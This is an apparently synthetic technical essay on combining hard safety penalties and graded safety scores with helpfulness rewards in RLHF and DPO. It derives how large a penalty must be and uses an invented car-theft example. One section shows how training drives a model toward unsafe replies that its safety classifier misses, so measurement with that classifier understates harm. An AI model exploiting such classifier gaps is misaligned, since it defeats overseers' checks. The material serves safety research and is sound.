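# Hard safety penalties and soft safety scores in preference-based training of language models

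## How safety enters preference-based training

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and finally adjust it towards responses that people prefer. This last stage is called preference-based training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to give each response a numerical reward, and developers train the language model to produce responses with higher rewards.

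Most preference comparisons record which response was more useful. The most useful response to a dangerous request is often also the most harmful, so data meant to teach helpfulness can reward harm, as *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) points out. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) likewise starts from the observation that RLHF makes models more helpful without fully preventing unsafe responses. Developers therefore add a separate safety signal to the reward. Some subtract a large fixed penalty from the reward for every response that a classifier marks as unsafe, and others mix in a graded score for how safe the response is. Which works better, and at what strength, depends on how the reward is produced and how training uses it.

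### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a note of which one the annotator chose. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparison. If two responses score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

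$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the two responses score 2 and 1. The formula gives the first a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, of being preferred, so about three in four annotators should pick it. With a gap of 3 instead of 1, the probability is 0.95. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, that loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they chose the other, in which case training pulls the two scores together.

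Only the difference $r_1 - r_2$ appears in the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding one constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the training loss or the ranking of responses to each prompt. A score of 3 may therefore mean different things on a cooking question and a chemistry question, and a score of zero has no special meaning. (Reward models fitted by regression to absolute ratings are an exception, since the ratings fix the level of the scores, but the pairwise kind is the most common.) Only the reward gap, the difference in total reward between two responses to the same prompt, is meaningful, so a safety term can have an effect only by changing that gap.

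### Reward minus distance

The reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and a model that pursues its score without restraint ends up exploiting its errors. Lambert's examples of runs gone wrong include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and readable mathematical reasoning that arrives at wildly incorrect answers. The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the reference model, the model that training starts from. In most cases this is the version already tuned on instructions. Training then maximises

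$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that $\pi$ itself produces, of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model contributes log 10, about 2.3, to that average.

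The KL coefficient β converts this distance into units of reward. The tenfold increase offsets 2.3 points of reward at β = 1 but only 0.23 at β = 0.1, so the same reward gap can move the model much further when β is small. In the objective's exact solution, every reward gap is divided by β. The effect of a penalty of 10 therefore depends on β and on the reward scale, meaning the typical spread of helpfulness rewards.

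### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works on responses that the model generates during training. The reward model scores each response, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word). Another network, the value function, predicts at each token how much reward the response will earn. The advantage is the outcome minus this prediction, and PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. To keep updates small, PPO tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and stops encouraging further change once the ratio passes a set limit in the intended direction. Safe RLHF, which Nguyen and colleagues use as a baseline, uses PPO with one model for reward and another for harm.

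Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. The clipping resembles PPO's, but the KL penalty is normally part of the training loss rather than the reward. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that subtracting the average removes any prompt-specific offset in the reward model's scores, so GRPO too responds only to differences in reward. The division also matters for safety, because one heavily penalised response changes the advantages of all the others in its group.

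Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses. Under the KL-regularised objective a trained model's probabilities already imply a reward, namely β times the logarithm of how much more likely a response is than under the reference model. Putting that implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that the training code can compute from stored pairs:

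$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right),$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round weigh most in the update. Because DPO never scores a fresh response, there is no step at which a penalty could come off, and safety has to enter through the pairs or through the loss. SafeDPO, a variant that Nguyen and colleagues describe, uses both routes: it swaps the labels when the preferred response is unsafe and the other one safe, and it demands an extra margin between them.

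### Flags, hard penalties and soft scores

A flag is a yes/no judgement, by a classifier, a rule or a person, that a response is unsafe. Judging the request instead leads to inconsistent results. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse malicious prompts. The model answered in full when a prompt asked, in the style of a technical exercise, for the circuit values needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound at a distance, but refused outright when a second prompt asked for the same information more bluntly. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which deals with models that read images as well as text, does not have its scorer judge whether the prompt is harmful, on the ground that a reward that took the prompt into account would push the model toward refusing everything.

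A hard penalty either subtracts a fixed amount $C$ from the reward of every flagged response or replaces that reward with a fixed low one. Nguyen and colleagues write the first version as $r(x,y) - C\,s(x,y)$, where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 otherwise. *SafeSearch* (2025), a method for models that search the web, uses the second version, giving an unsafe final response a fixed negative reward and a safe one its helpfulness score. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of safety classifiers, describes a similar rule in which a flagged response receives the lower of −10 and its helpfulness score, and a refusal receives the lower of −5 and its helpfulness score.

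Subtracting a penalty C from a flagged response's reward has a different effect from replacing that reward with a fixed low value. Subtraction changes the gap between a flagged and an unflagged response by exactly C, regardless of where the reward model places its zero. With a fixed low reward, the gap depends on how the unflagged response scores. If ordinary safe responses to a prompt score around −9, a fixed reward of −10 hardly separates them from the unsafe ones.

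A soft safety score grades how safe a response is, and the developer combines it with the helpfulness reward. Yuan and colleagues score each response from 0 (a severe or definite violation) to 1 (full compliance with the policy), with values in between for borderline cases, and multiply this by a helpfulness score on the same range. OpenAI used this approach in GPT-5, so it is one of the few schemes with published evidence from a large commercial model. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) takes its grades from a moderation service that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. It applies them only to harmful prompts and uses a general preference reward for harmless ones. In *Safety as a Budget*, the penalty is the estimated probability that a response gives real help with a harmful request, without converting that probability to a yes or no.

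Hard penalties and soft scores differ in the values the safety signal can take, not in whether it is weighted. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) adds up weighted terms for safety, helpfulness, over-refusal and efficiency, as a soft scheme would, but its safety term can only be 0 or 1. An unsafe response therefore loses exactly the safety weight, so the term acts as a hard penalty of that size.

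### One request, three replies

Suppose a user asks for step-by-step instructions for starting a particular model of car without its key, and gives no reason. One reply lists the steps. Another refuses in one sentence. A third gives safe partial help by explaining in general terms how immobilisers work and where keyless systems are weak, and by suggesting a dealer or locksmith to someone who has lost a key. The OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe makes a similar distinction. It permits broad overviews of common car theft methods but disallows guidance that would materially help someone carry out a theft.

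The helpfulness rewards and safety scores below are invented. The hard scheme subtracts a penalty of C = 10 from the helpfulness reward of a flagged reply, and the soft scheme adds the safety score times a weight to the helpfulness reward.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Flag | Hard, C = 10 | Safety score | Soft, weight 1 | Soft, weight 5 | Soft, weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 3.0 | yes | −7.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
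| Safe partial help | 1.5 | no | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 28.5 |
| Flat refusal | −1.0 | no | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 29.0 |

Without a safety term, training favours full compliance over partial help by 1.5 points. The hard penalty puts full compliance last and leaves partial help 2.5 points ahead of the refusal, as before. Any penalty C above 1.5 would put partial help first, and any C above 4 would also put full compliance last.

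Under the soft scheme, the winning response depends on the safety weight. At a weight of 1, full compliance wins because partial help is only 0.8 points safer and 1.5 points less helpful. Partial help wins once the weight passes about 1.9. Above 25, refusal wins because it is 0.1 points safer than partial help, and that difference multiplied by the weight exceeds the 2.5-point difference in helpfulness.

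Errors in the safety signal can change which reply ranks first. If the classifier wrongly flags the partial help, perhaps because it mentions theft, the hard scheme gives it −8.5. The refusal then ranks first at −1.0, and partial help falls below even full compliance. If the classifier misses the full compliance, that reply keeps its 3.0 and ranks first. Under the soft scheme at weight 5, wrongly lowering the safety score of partial help from 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce its total to 4.5, still ahead of the refusal. The two would tie if the score fell to 0.5. Wrongly raising the safety score of full compliance from 0.1 to 0.5 would bring its total to 5.5, still below the 6.0 for partial help.

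Yuan and colleagues multiply the helpfulness and safety scores, so their reward needs no weight to balance the two. Suppose compliance, partial help and refusal have rescaled helpfulness scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and safety scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. Their rewards are then 0.09, 0.54 and 0.20. But if the scorer mistook the violation in the compliant response for a mild one and gave it a safety score of 0.7, compliance would get the highest reward, 0.63.

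### The question in dispute

Critics of graded scores object that helpfulness can outweigh them, as it does in the table at weight 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this as the problem with a weighted sum. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), which trains an agent to adjust prompts without changing the language model, uses a hard rule for this reason. A response that breaks a critical safety condition, such as one on hate or violence, earns no reward however good it is, so the agent cannot gain by trading safety for quality. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* offers some further support, since its early runs with similar weights on safety and on over-refusal (refusing requests that are safe to answer) swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely. However, it gives no figures for this, and the observation is more about balancing two safety-related terms than about helpfulness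 outweighing safety.

Critics of large fixed penalties argue that they teach models to refuse and damage the rest of the reward. A fixed penalty is the same for a borderline phrase as for complete instructions for causing harm, whereas Yuan and colleagues want the penalty to rise with severity. Nguyen and colleagues defend a hard penalty in principle, but found that the largest values they tried lowered helpfulness without making responses any safer. That result comes from a half-billion-parameter model and a single dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

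The table suggests that, in theory, a hard penalty leaves every gap between unflagged replies unchanged, while a heavily weighted soft score reorders them. If the second complaint is right and large constants do damage the ranking of safe responses, the cause must be wrong flags or how the training algorithm handles very large numbers.

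## How large a penalty has to be

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, so β and the rewards are enough to calculate a penalty's effect before training. The solution describes the model that perfect optimisation would produce. Real runs stop short of that, but the solution gives the smallest penalty that could work even under ideal conditions.

### The exact solution with a penalty

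Fix one prompt $x$, and let $s(x,y)$ be 1 for a flagged response and 0 for any other. With a subtracted penalty, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - C\,s(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total. That is only possible if the value of a little extra probability, $r - Cs - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta$, is the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

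$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{(r - Cs)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Before that division, each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's total reward.

Dividing the probabilities of two responses cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves three factors:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\cdot e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}\cdot e^{-C(s_1-s_2)/\beta}.$$

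Nguyen and colleagues prove this formula and link its middle factor to the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, $e^{r_1-r_2}$ is the odds that an annotator finds $y_1$ more helpful than $y_2$, so the middle factor is those odds raised to the power 1/β.

The penalty appears only in the last factor. If $y_1$ is flagged and $y_2$ is not, that factor is $e^{-C/\beta}$, whatever the two responses' rewards and their probabilities under the reference model. Summing over all responses shows that the penalty also divides the overall odds of a flagged response by $e^{C/\beta}$. This reduction depends only on the ratio $C/\beta$, so a published value of $C$ is of little use without the $\beta$ used with it. For example, a penalty of 5 divides the odds by about 148 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.5$.

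If neither response is flagged, $s_1 - s_2$ is zero and the penalty disappears from the formula. In the car example, partial help earned 2.5 points more than a flat refusal. At β = 1, training therefore raises the ratio of partial help's probability to the refusal's to about 12 times its value under the reference model, whether C is 0 or 1,000. The probability that the flagged replies lose goes to the unflagged ones in proportion to the probability they already had.

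The penalty also cancels when both responses are flagged. A hard penalty makes all violations rarer by the same factor, so it does not favour mild violations over severe ones. Among the unsafe replies that still get through, training favours those with the highest helpfulness reward, which may be the most severe.

### How the unsafe share falls as C rises

Suppose the reference model gives an unsafe reply to some prompt 20% of the time, and every unsafe reply earns 2 points more helpfulness reward than every safe one. (Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2 means that 88% of annotators would pick the unsafe reply.) Write $q$ for the reference model's unsafe share and $a$ for the reward advantage of unsafe replies. The trained model's unsafe share is then

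$$\frac{q\,e^{(a-C)/\beta}}{q\,e^{(a-C)/\beta} + (1-q)}.$$

The table works this out for three values of β.

| Penalty C | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 1 | 29% | 40% | 65% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.008% | 0.000003% |

At β = 1 and without a penalty, preference training raises the unsafe share from 20% to 65%. A penalty of C = 2 exactly offsets the reward advantage of the unsafe replies and brings the share back to 20% at every β, so the reward advantage is a natural first threshold for C. Larger penalties reduce the share quickly. At β = 1, it falls to 1.2% at C = 5 and to 0.008%, or about one reply in 12,000, at C = 10.

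A smaller β amplifies the gap between the penalty C and the unsafe response's helpfulness advantage, so lowering β makes the model safer when C is above 2 and less safe when C is below 2. If a team halved β to get more out of its helpfulness reward but left the penalty at 1, the unsafe share would rise from 40% to 65%.

The formula can also be solved for the penalty that brings the unsafe share down to a target ε:

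$$C = a + \beta\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \beta\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the example at β = 1, a target of one unsafe reply in a thousand requires a penalty of 2 − 1.4 + 6.9, or about 7.5. Each further tenfold reduction in unsafe replies adds ln 10, or about 2.3 points. The required penalty rises one-for-one with the reward advantage but depends only logarithmically on the target and the starting share.

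### Even and uneven gaps

A hard penalty creates the same gap between flagged and unflagged replies on every prompt, while the gap from a soft safety score can vary from prompt to prompt because it depends on how the scorer grades the two replies.

Suppose a graded scorer, after weighting, separates unsafe replies from safe ones by 5 points on 90% of prompts but by only 1 point on the other 10%, perhaps because the harm there is expressed in technical language that the scorer rates as mild. Everything else stays as in the example at β = 1. The unsafe share is 1.2% on the well-separated prompts and 40% on the others, or 5.2% overall. A constant penalty equal to the average gap, 4.6 points, would leave 1.8% of replies unsafe, about a third as many.

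The difference comes from the exponential. Widening the gap from 4.6 to 5 on nine prompts in ten lowers their unsafe share only from 1.8% to 1.2%, because there was little left to remove. Narrowing it from 4.6 to 1 on the tenth prompt raises that prompt's share from 1.8% to 40%. The unsafe share is a convex function of the gap wherever the share is below one half, so in that range, varying the gap around a fixed average raises the mean unsafe share. The hard penalty does better here because its gap is the same on every prompt, and a soft score that separated safe from unsafe replies by 4.6 points on every prompt would do just as well.

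Raising the weight on the soft score can make up for the weak prompts. To match the 1.2% that a constant penalty of 5 achieves, the weight in this example would have to be about 2.6 times as large, which widens the gaps to 12.9 and 2.6. But this would also multiply every difference in safety score between two safe replies by the same factor, making the score more likely to rank a refusal above safe partial help, as in the car example.

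The comparison assumed that unsafe replies have the same reward advantage on every prompt, but the advantage probably varies. If it is 0 on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, a constant penalty of 5 leaves 0.2% of replies unsafe on the first half and 8.4% on the second, or 4.3% overall. A graded score with a gap of 3 where the advantage is 0 and 7 where it is 4 would have the same average of 5 but bring the overall rate back down to 1.2%. So a soft score can beat a constant penalty of the same average size if its gaps are widest where the helpfulness reward most strongly favours the unsafe reply. The usual ways of building graded scores don't ensure this, because a safety grade reflects how bad the harm is, and the helpfulness reward may favour a mildly harmful reply just as strongly as a gravely harmful one. A developer can check by plotting the safety score gap against the helpfulness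 reward gap on a sample of prompts.

### A penalty large enough for every prompt

The formula for C above needs each prompt's reward advantage and starting share, which are unknown for prompts outside the sample. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove a single bound for all prompts, assuming that every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and that, on every prompt, the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least some positive δ.

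The proof takes a single prompt and bounds the two halves of $Z(x)$. The unsafe responses have a reference probability of at most 1 − δ between them, and none earns more than $r_{\max} - C$, so their part of the sum is at most $(1-\delta)\,e^{(r_{\max}-C)/\beta}$. The safe responses have a reference probability of at least δ and earn at least $r_{\min}$, so their part is at least $\delta\,e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$. The odds of an unsafe response therefore satisfy

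$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} \le \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}-C}{\beta}\right).$$

To keep the unsafe share at or below ε, it is enough that the right-hand side is at most ε/(1 − ε). Taking logarithms gives

$$C \;\ge\; (r_{\max}-r_{\min}) + \beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is the earlier formula for C in the worst case, where the reward advantage is the whole reward range and the reference model's unsafe share is 1 − δ.

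The published proof has a slip that could mislead someone who codes from it. Kim and colleagues first write the exponent as r/β − C, with the penalty outside the division, then switch to (r − C)/β when they bound the unsafe half. Only (r − C)/β follows from the objective, and it yields their final bound. The first form would make the required C ten times too large at β = 0.1.

For a reward range of 10, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.001 and β = 1, the bound is 10 + 4.6 + 6.9, or about 21.5. In the worst case that the bound allows for, the reference model gives 99% of its probability to unsafe replies that all earn 10, and 1% to safe replies that all earn 0. At C = 21.5 the exact solution is then unsafe 0.1% of the time, which is the target, so a smaller penalty would not be enough for such a prompt. At C = 20 the unsafe share is 0.4%, and at C = 15 it is 40%.

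Most prompts are far from this worst case. In the running example, where 80% of the reference model's replies are safe and the reward advantage is 2, the bound's penalty of 21.5 would leave fewer than one unsafe reply in a billion, but a penalty of 7.5 was enough to meet the target. If training reached the exact solution, the excess penalty would do no harm, because it does not change the ranking of unflagged replies.

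The reward range in the bound should be the range among responses to the same prompt, because the proof fixes one prompt from the start and, as *Poolwise* showed, a pairwise reward model's scores can carry a different offset on each prompt. If scores run from −10 to 10 across a dataset but never span more than 6 points on any one prompt, the range to use is 6, and the bound falls from 31.5 to 17.5. The largest observed gap is unstable, though, because a reward model can give an odd response an extreme score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume bounded rewards for technical convenience, and suggest avoiding the assumption by rescaling or by using a bound that holds with high probability.

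β matters less here than one might expect. At β = 0.1 the same figures give 11.15, of which 10 is the reward range. With a small β a penalty only slightly larger than the range is already sufficient, and with a large β the two logarithms dominate.

The assumption about δ needs close examination because a model tuned only to be helpful might answer some requests unsafely almost every time. Kim and colleagues call the assumption mild because a safe refusal can always be among the responses, but this does not establish how likely the reference model is to produce one. In theory, a very small δ is manageable because the bound grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, reaching just 30.7 at δ = one in a million. But a reply that appears once in a million samples will not turn up in training that learns from sampled replies, so a prompt like that needs safe examples from elsewhere. If δ is zero,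 every reply the reference model can produce is flagged, so the penalty applies to all of them, cancels in every comparison, and leaves ordinary helpfulness training.

No finite penalty brings the unsafe share to exactly zero, because the exponential is always positive. As C grows, however, the solution converges to the best model under an absolute ban on unsafe responses. Kim and colleagues' derivation shows that, at any given C, the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, summed over all safe and unsafe responses, equal twice the unsafe share. If a penalty leaves 0.1% of responses unsafe, the differences therefore total only 0.2 percentage points.

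### What missed flags leave behind

All of this assumes that the classifier flags every unsafe response. The penalty applies only to flagged responses, so it has no effect on unsafe ones that the classifier misses.

In the earlier example, the reference model is unsafe 20% of the time, unsafe replies have a reward advantage of 2, and β = 1. If the classifier misses 5% of the unsafe replies, these missed replies make up 1% of all replies under the reference model. Training multiplies their odds relative to safe replies by $e^2$, about 7.4, because they keep their helpfulness advantage and are not penalized. With C = 5, the trained model is unsafe 9.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% if the classifier were perfect. Raising C to 10 lowers the rate to 8.5%, and an infinite penalty gives the same rate to one decimal place.

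In general, if the classifier misses a fraction $m$ of unsafe replies, the unsafe share cannot fall below

$$\frac{m\,q\,e^{a/\beta}}{m\,q\,e^{a/\beta} + (1-q)},$$

a figure that does not contain C at all. To get the floor down to 1% in the example, the classifier would have to miss no more than about 0.55% of unsafe replies. That is nine times fewer misses than before, and no change to the penalty can substitute for it.

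Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the floor on the unsafe share from 8.5% to 41%, because the missed replies gain by a factor of $e^{a/\beta}$, which rises from 7.4 to 55. A small β strengthens both the penalty on flagged replies and the incentive to produce missed ones. Stronger optimisation with an imperfect classifier therefore concentrates the model's unsafe replies among the ones the classifier misses. A developer who measures the result with the same classifier will underestimate the unsafe share. In the example, at β = 1 and C = 5, the classifier would flag 1.1% of the trained model's replies, while the true unsafe share would be 9.4%.

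The calculation assumes that the classifier misses the same unsafe replies every time. Random misses do far less harm. If a judge misses each unsafe reply with a probability of 5%, independently on every reading, the expected penalty for each one is 4.75 when C = 5. The unsafe share is then 1.6%, and raising C can bring it as close to zero as desired. Having a judge score the same unsafe replies several times would show which kind of error it makes. A classifier that always returns the same answer for the same text makes only errors that repeat on every reading, which are the more harmful kind.

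Missed flags are also where a graded score has an advantage over a hard threshold. A classifier that gives an unsafe reply a score just under its cut-off charges it nothing, whereas a soft score would still charge it something. If the missed 5% in the example each lost 2 points and the other unsafe replies lost 5, the unsafe share would be 2.4% where the hard penalty left 9.4%. A reply that the scorer takes for entirely harmless escapes both schemes. (The opposite error, a flag on a safe reply, sends the model towards refusal and belongs with that subject.)

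### Sufficient penalties in reinforcement learning

The question of how large a penalty has to be arose in robotics and control before it arose for language models. In those fields, an agent takes many steps, and some states count as failures, such as a robot falling off a shelf. Engineers often subtract a large number from the reward on failure. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, for systems without randomness, there is a finite threshold above which any penalty has two effects. Every optimal controller avoids failure from any state where failure is avoidable, and it is also the best controller for the original task among the safe ones.

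For steps in discrete time their threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{Q_U}-R_{Q_V}}{\gamma} - \inf V\right].$$

Here γ is the discount factor, by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay, and $T$ is the longest time that failure can take once it has become unavoidable. $R_U$ is the highest reward available during that time, the middle term is the largest immediate gain from the step that makes failure unavoidable, and $\inf V$ is the lowest value of any state that is still safe. The bracket is the most that an agent could gain by failing. The factor in front corrects for delay. With γ = 0.9 and failure 20 steps away, discounting removes nearly 88% of the penalty's weight in the decision that makes failure unavoidable, so the penalty has to be about eight times as large as it would be without the delay.

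The threshold depends heavily on the details of the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must hold its orbit, with γ = 0.6. When the agent received reward only at the target state, it needed at most a very small penalty. When the reward was 1 anywhere near the target height, regardless of speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the agent could collect reward on its way to a crash. A reward that penalized speed and thrust raised the threshold to 136.

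Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, treat tasks with some randomness, in which an episode ends at either a safe or an unsafe state. They replace the reward at unsafe end states with a fixed low value, which must lie below

$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}\right\}.$$

$D$ is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, and κ, which they call controllability, measures how much the choice of actions affects the chance of ending safely. κ is 1 when actions fully determine the outcome and approaches 0 when the outcome is almost entirely due to chance. The penalty must be larger when episodes are longer or actions affect the outcome less. Their theorem also states that any penalty smaller than the one they derive makes the optimal policy unsafe whatever the task reward, but this can only be true for the worst-case reward. For example,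 in a single choice between a safe option with a reward of 5 and an unsafe one, any reward below 5 for the unsafe option is enough to make the safe option optimal.

Estimating $D$ and κ from experience is hard, so their algorithm instead sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values that the agent's value function has predicted so far. On a small grid with a lava square, where a quarter of the agent's moves were random, small fixed penalties led to unsafe behaviour and large ones slowed learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a simulated navigation task, the algorithm failed far less often than three standard algorithms, two of them built for constraints, but earned lower returns.

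Much of this carries over in simplified form. If a whole reply is treated as a single action, there are no later steps, and a discount shrinks the reward and the penalty equally because they arrive together. The generator's choice fully determines which reply appears, so κ is 1. Both thresholds then reduce to the spread of task rewards, which is the leading term in the bound by Kim and colleagues. Developers can also still estimate the penalty during training by logging the widest helpfulness gap between replies to the same prompt and keeping C above that gap plus the logarithmic terms.

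Without regularisation, an optimal agent always takes the better action, so a penalty slightly above the threshold removes failure completely. This no longer holds with a KL term. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier analysis with an entropy term, a bonus for keeping many actions possible. Entropy regularisation is KL regularisation towards a reference model that makes all actions equally likely, so this is the closest of the reinforcement-learning results to the language-model case. They prove that no finite penalty recovers the constrained problem exactly, because every action keeps some probability, but that a large enough penalty makes the probability of unsafe actions arbitrarily small. The most probable action is safe once the penalty passes a finite threshold. That last result would be less useful for language models, because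 always choosing the most probable next word need not produce the most probable reply.

In their grid experiment, an agent walks past a cliff. Policies became safer as the penalty rose and less safe as the temperature (the weight on entropy) rose, and a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty. Their advice to scale the penalty with the temperature matches the dependence on β in the exact solution.

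A penalty on finished replies can also change how replies begin, much as the agents in the multi-step setting stayed away from states with few safe actions left. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin in two ways, and that 90% of the continuations of the first opening are flagged and 10% of the second's. With equal helpfulness rewards and a very large C, the exact solution makes the model nine times as likely to choose the second opening as the first.

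The KL term even helps when the goal is a small non-zero risk. Massiani and colleagues showed in the 2021 paper that, without regularisation, a penalty cannot reliably hold an agent at such a risk. In their example, only one penalty value was compatible with the limit, and at that value every policy from never failing to always failing scored the same. With the KL term, the best model is unique and its unsafe share falls smoothly as C rises, so a developer can aim for a 1% unsafe share on a given prompt. Limiting average cost over all prompts is a different problem, which multipliers address.

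In theory, the only mistake is to choose C too small, but the same papers describe practical problems with large penalties. Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw large penalties slow learning, and the 2025 analysis warns of numerical instability when a penalty is very large and a neural network estimates values. The 2021 proof assumes that the values of safe and unsafe states are independent, which is not true when one network represents both. The paper leaves open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case. It suggests that the smallest sufficient penalty will probably be the best choice, as in ordinary numerical optimisation.

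## Ways to combine the safety signal with the helpfulness reward

The thresholds for C apply to one rule, which subtracts a constant from a flagged reply's helpfulness reward. Published systems use at least five other rules, and the same safety signal can produce very different reward gaps depending on the rule.

We can compare the methods on the car request from earlier, with one added reply called leaky help. Like safe partial help, it explains immobilisers in general terms, but it also names a device that defeats the lock on this model of car. The numbers are again invented. The classifier flags any reply with a safety score below 0.5, so it misses leaky help.

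| Reply | Helpfulness reward | Helpfulness from 0 to 1 | Safety score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| Leaky help | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | no |
| Safe partial help | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | no |
| Flat refusal | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | no |

### Six rules on the same four replies

Here $h$ is the helpfulness reward, $\hat h$ is the same judgement on a scale from 0 to 1, and $g$ is the safety score. The last rule in the table uses a function φ that equals $\ln(1+z)$ when $z$ is positive and $2z$ otherwise, so it flattens high safety scores and penalizes low ones more steeply.

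| Rule | Reward | Full compliance | Leaky help | Partial help | Refusal | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a constant | $h-10$ if flagged, otherwise $h$ | −7.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | hard |
| Fixed low value | −10 if flagged, otherwise $h$ | −10.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | hard |
| Switch at a threshold | $g$ if $g$ is below 0.15, otherwise $\hat h$ | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | between |
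| Weighted sum | $h + 5g$ | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | soft |
| Product | $\hat h \times g$ | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.20 | soft |
| Concave transformation | $h + \varphi(5g - 2.5)$ | −1.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 | between |

The two hard rules and the switch rank leaky help first. They don't penalize replies that pass the safety cut-off, so they rank the three that pass by helpfulness alone. The remaining rules use the full safety score and rank safe partial help first.

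Only gaps within a row are comparable, because rewards in different rows are on different scales and multiplying every reward and β by the same number leaves the exact solution unchanged. A useful check is to divide the reward gap between refusal and full compliance by the gap between partial help and refusal. The ratio is 2.4 for subtraction and 3.6 for the fixed value, but 0.53 for the concave rule, 0.32 for the product, and 0.25 for the switch and the sum. Under the last four, training favors partial help over refusal more strongly than it favors refusal over full compliance. This does little harm where the model readily finds partial help, but it matters on prompts where the model can realistically only comply or refuse.

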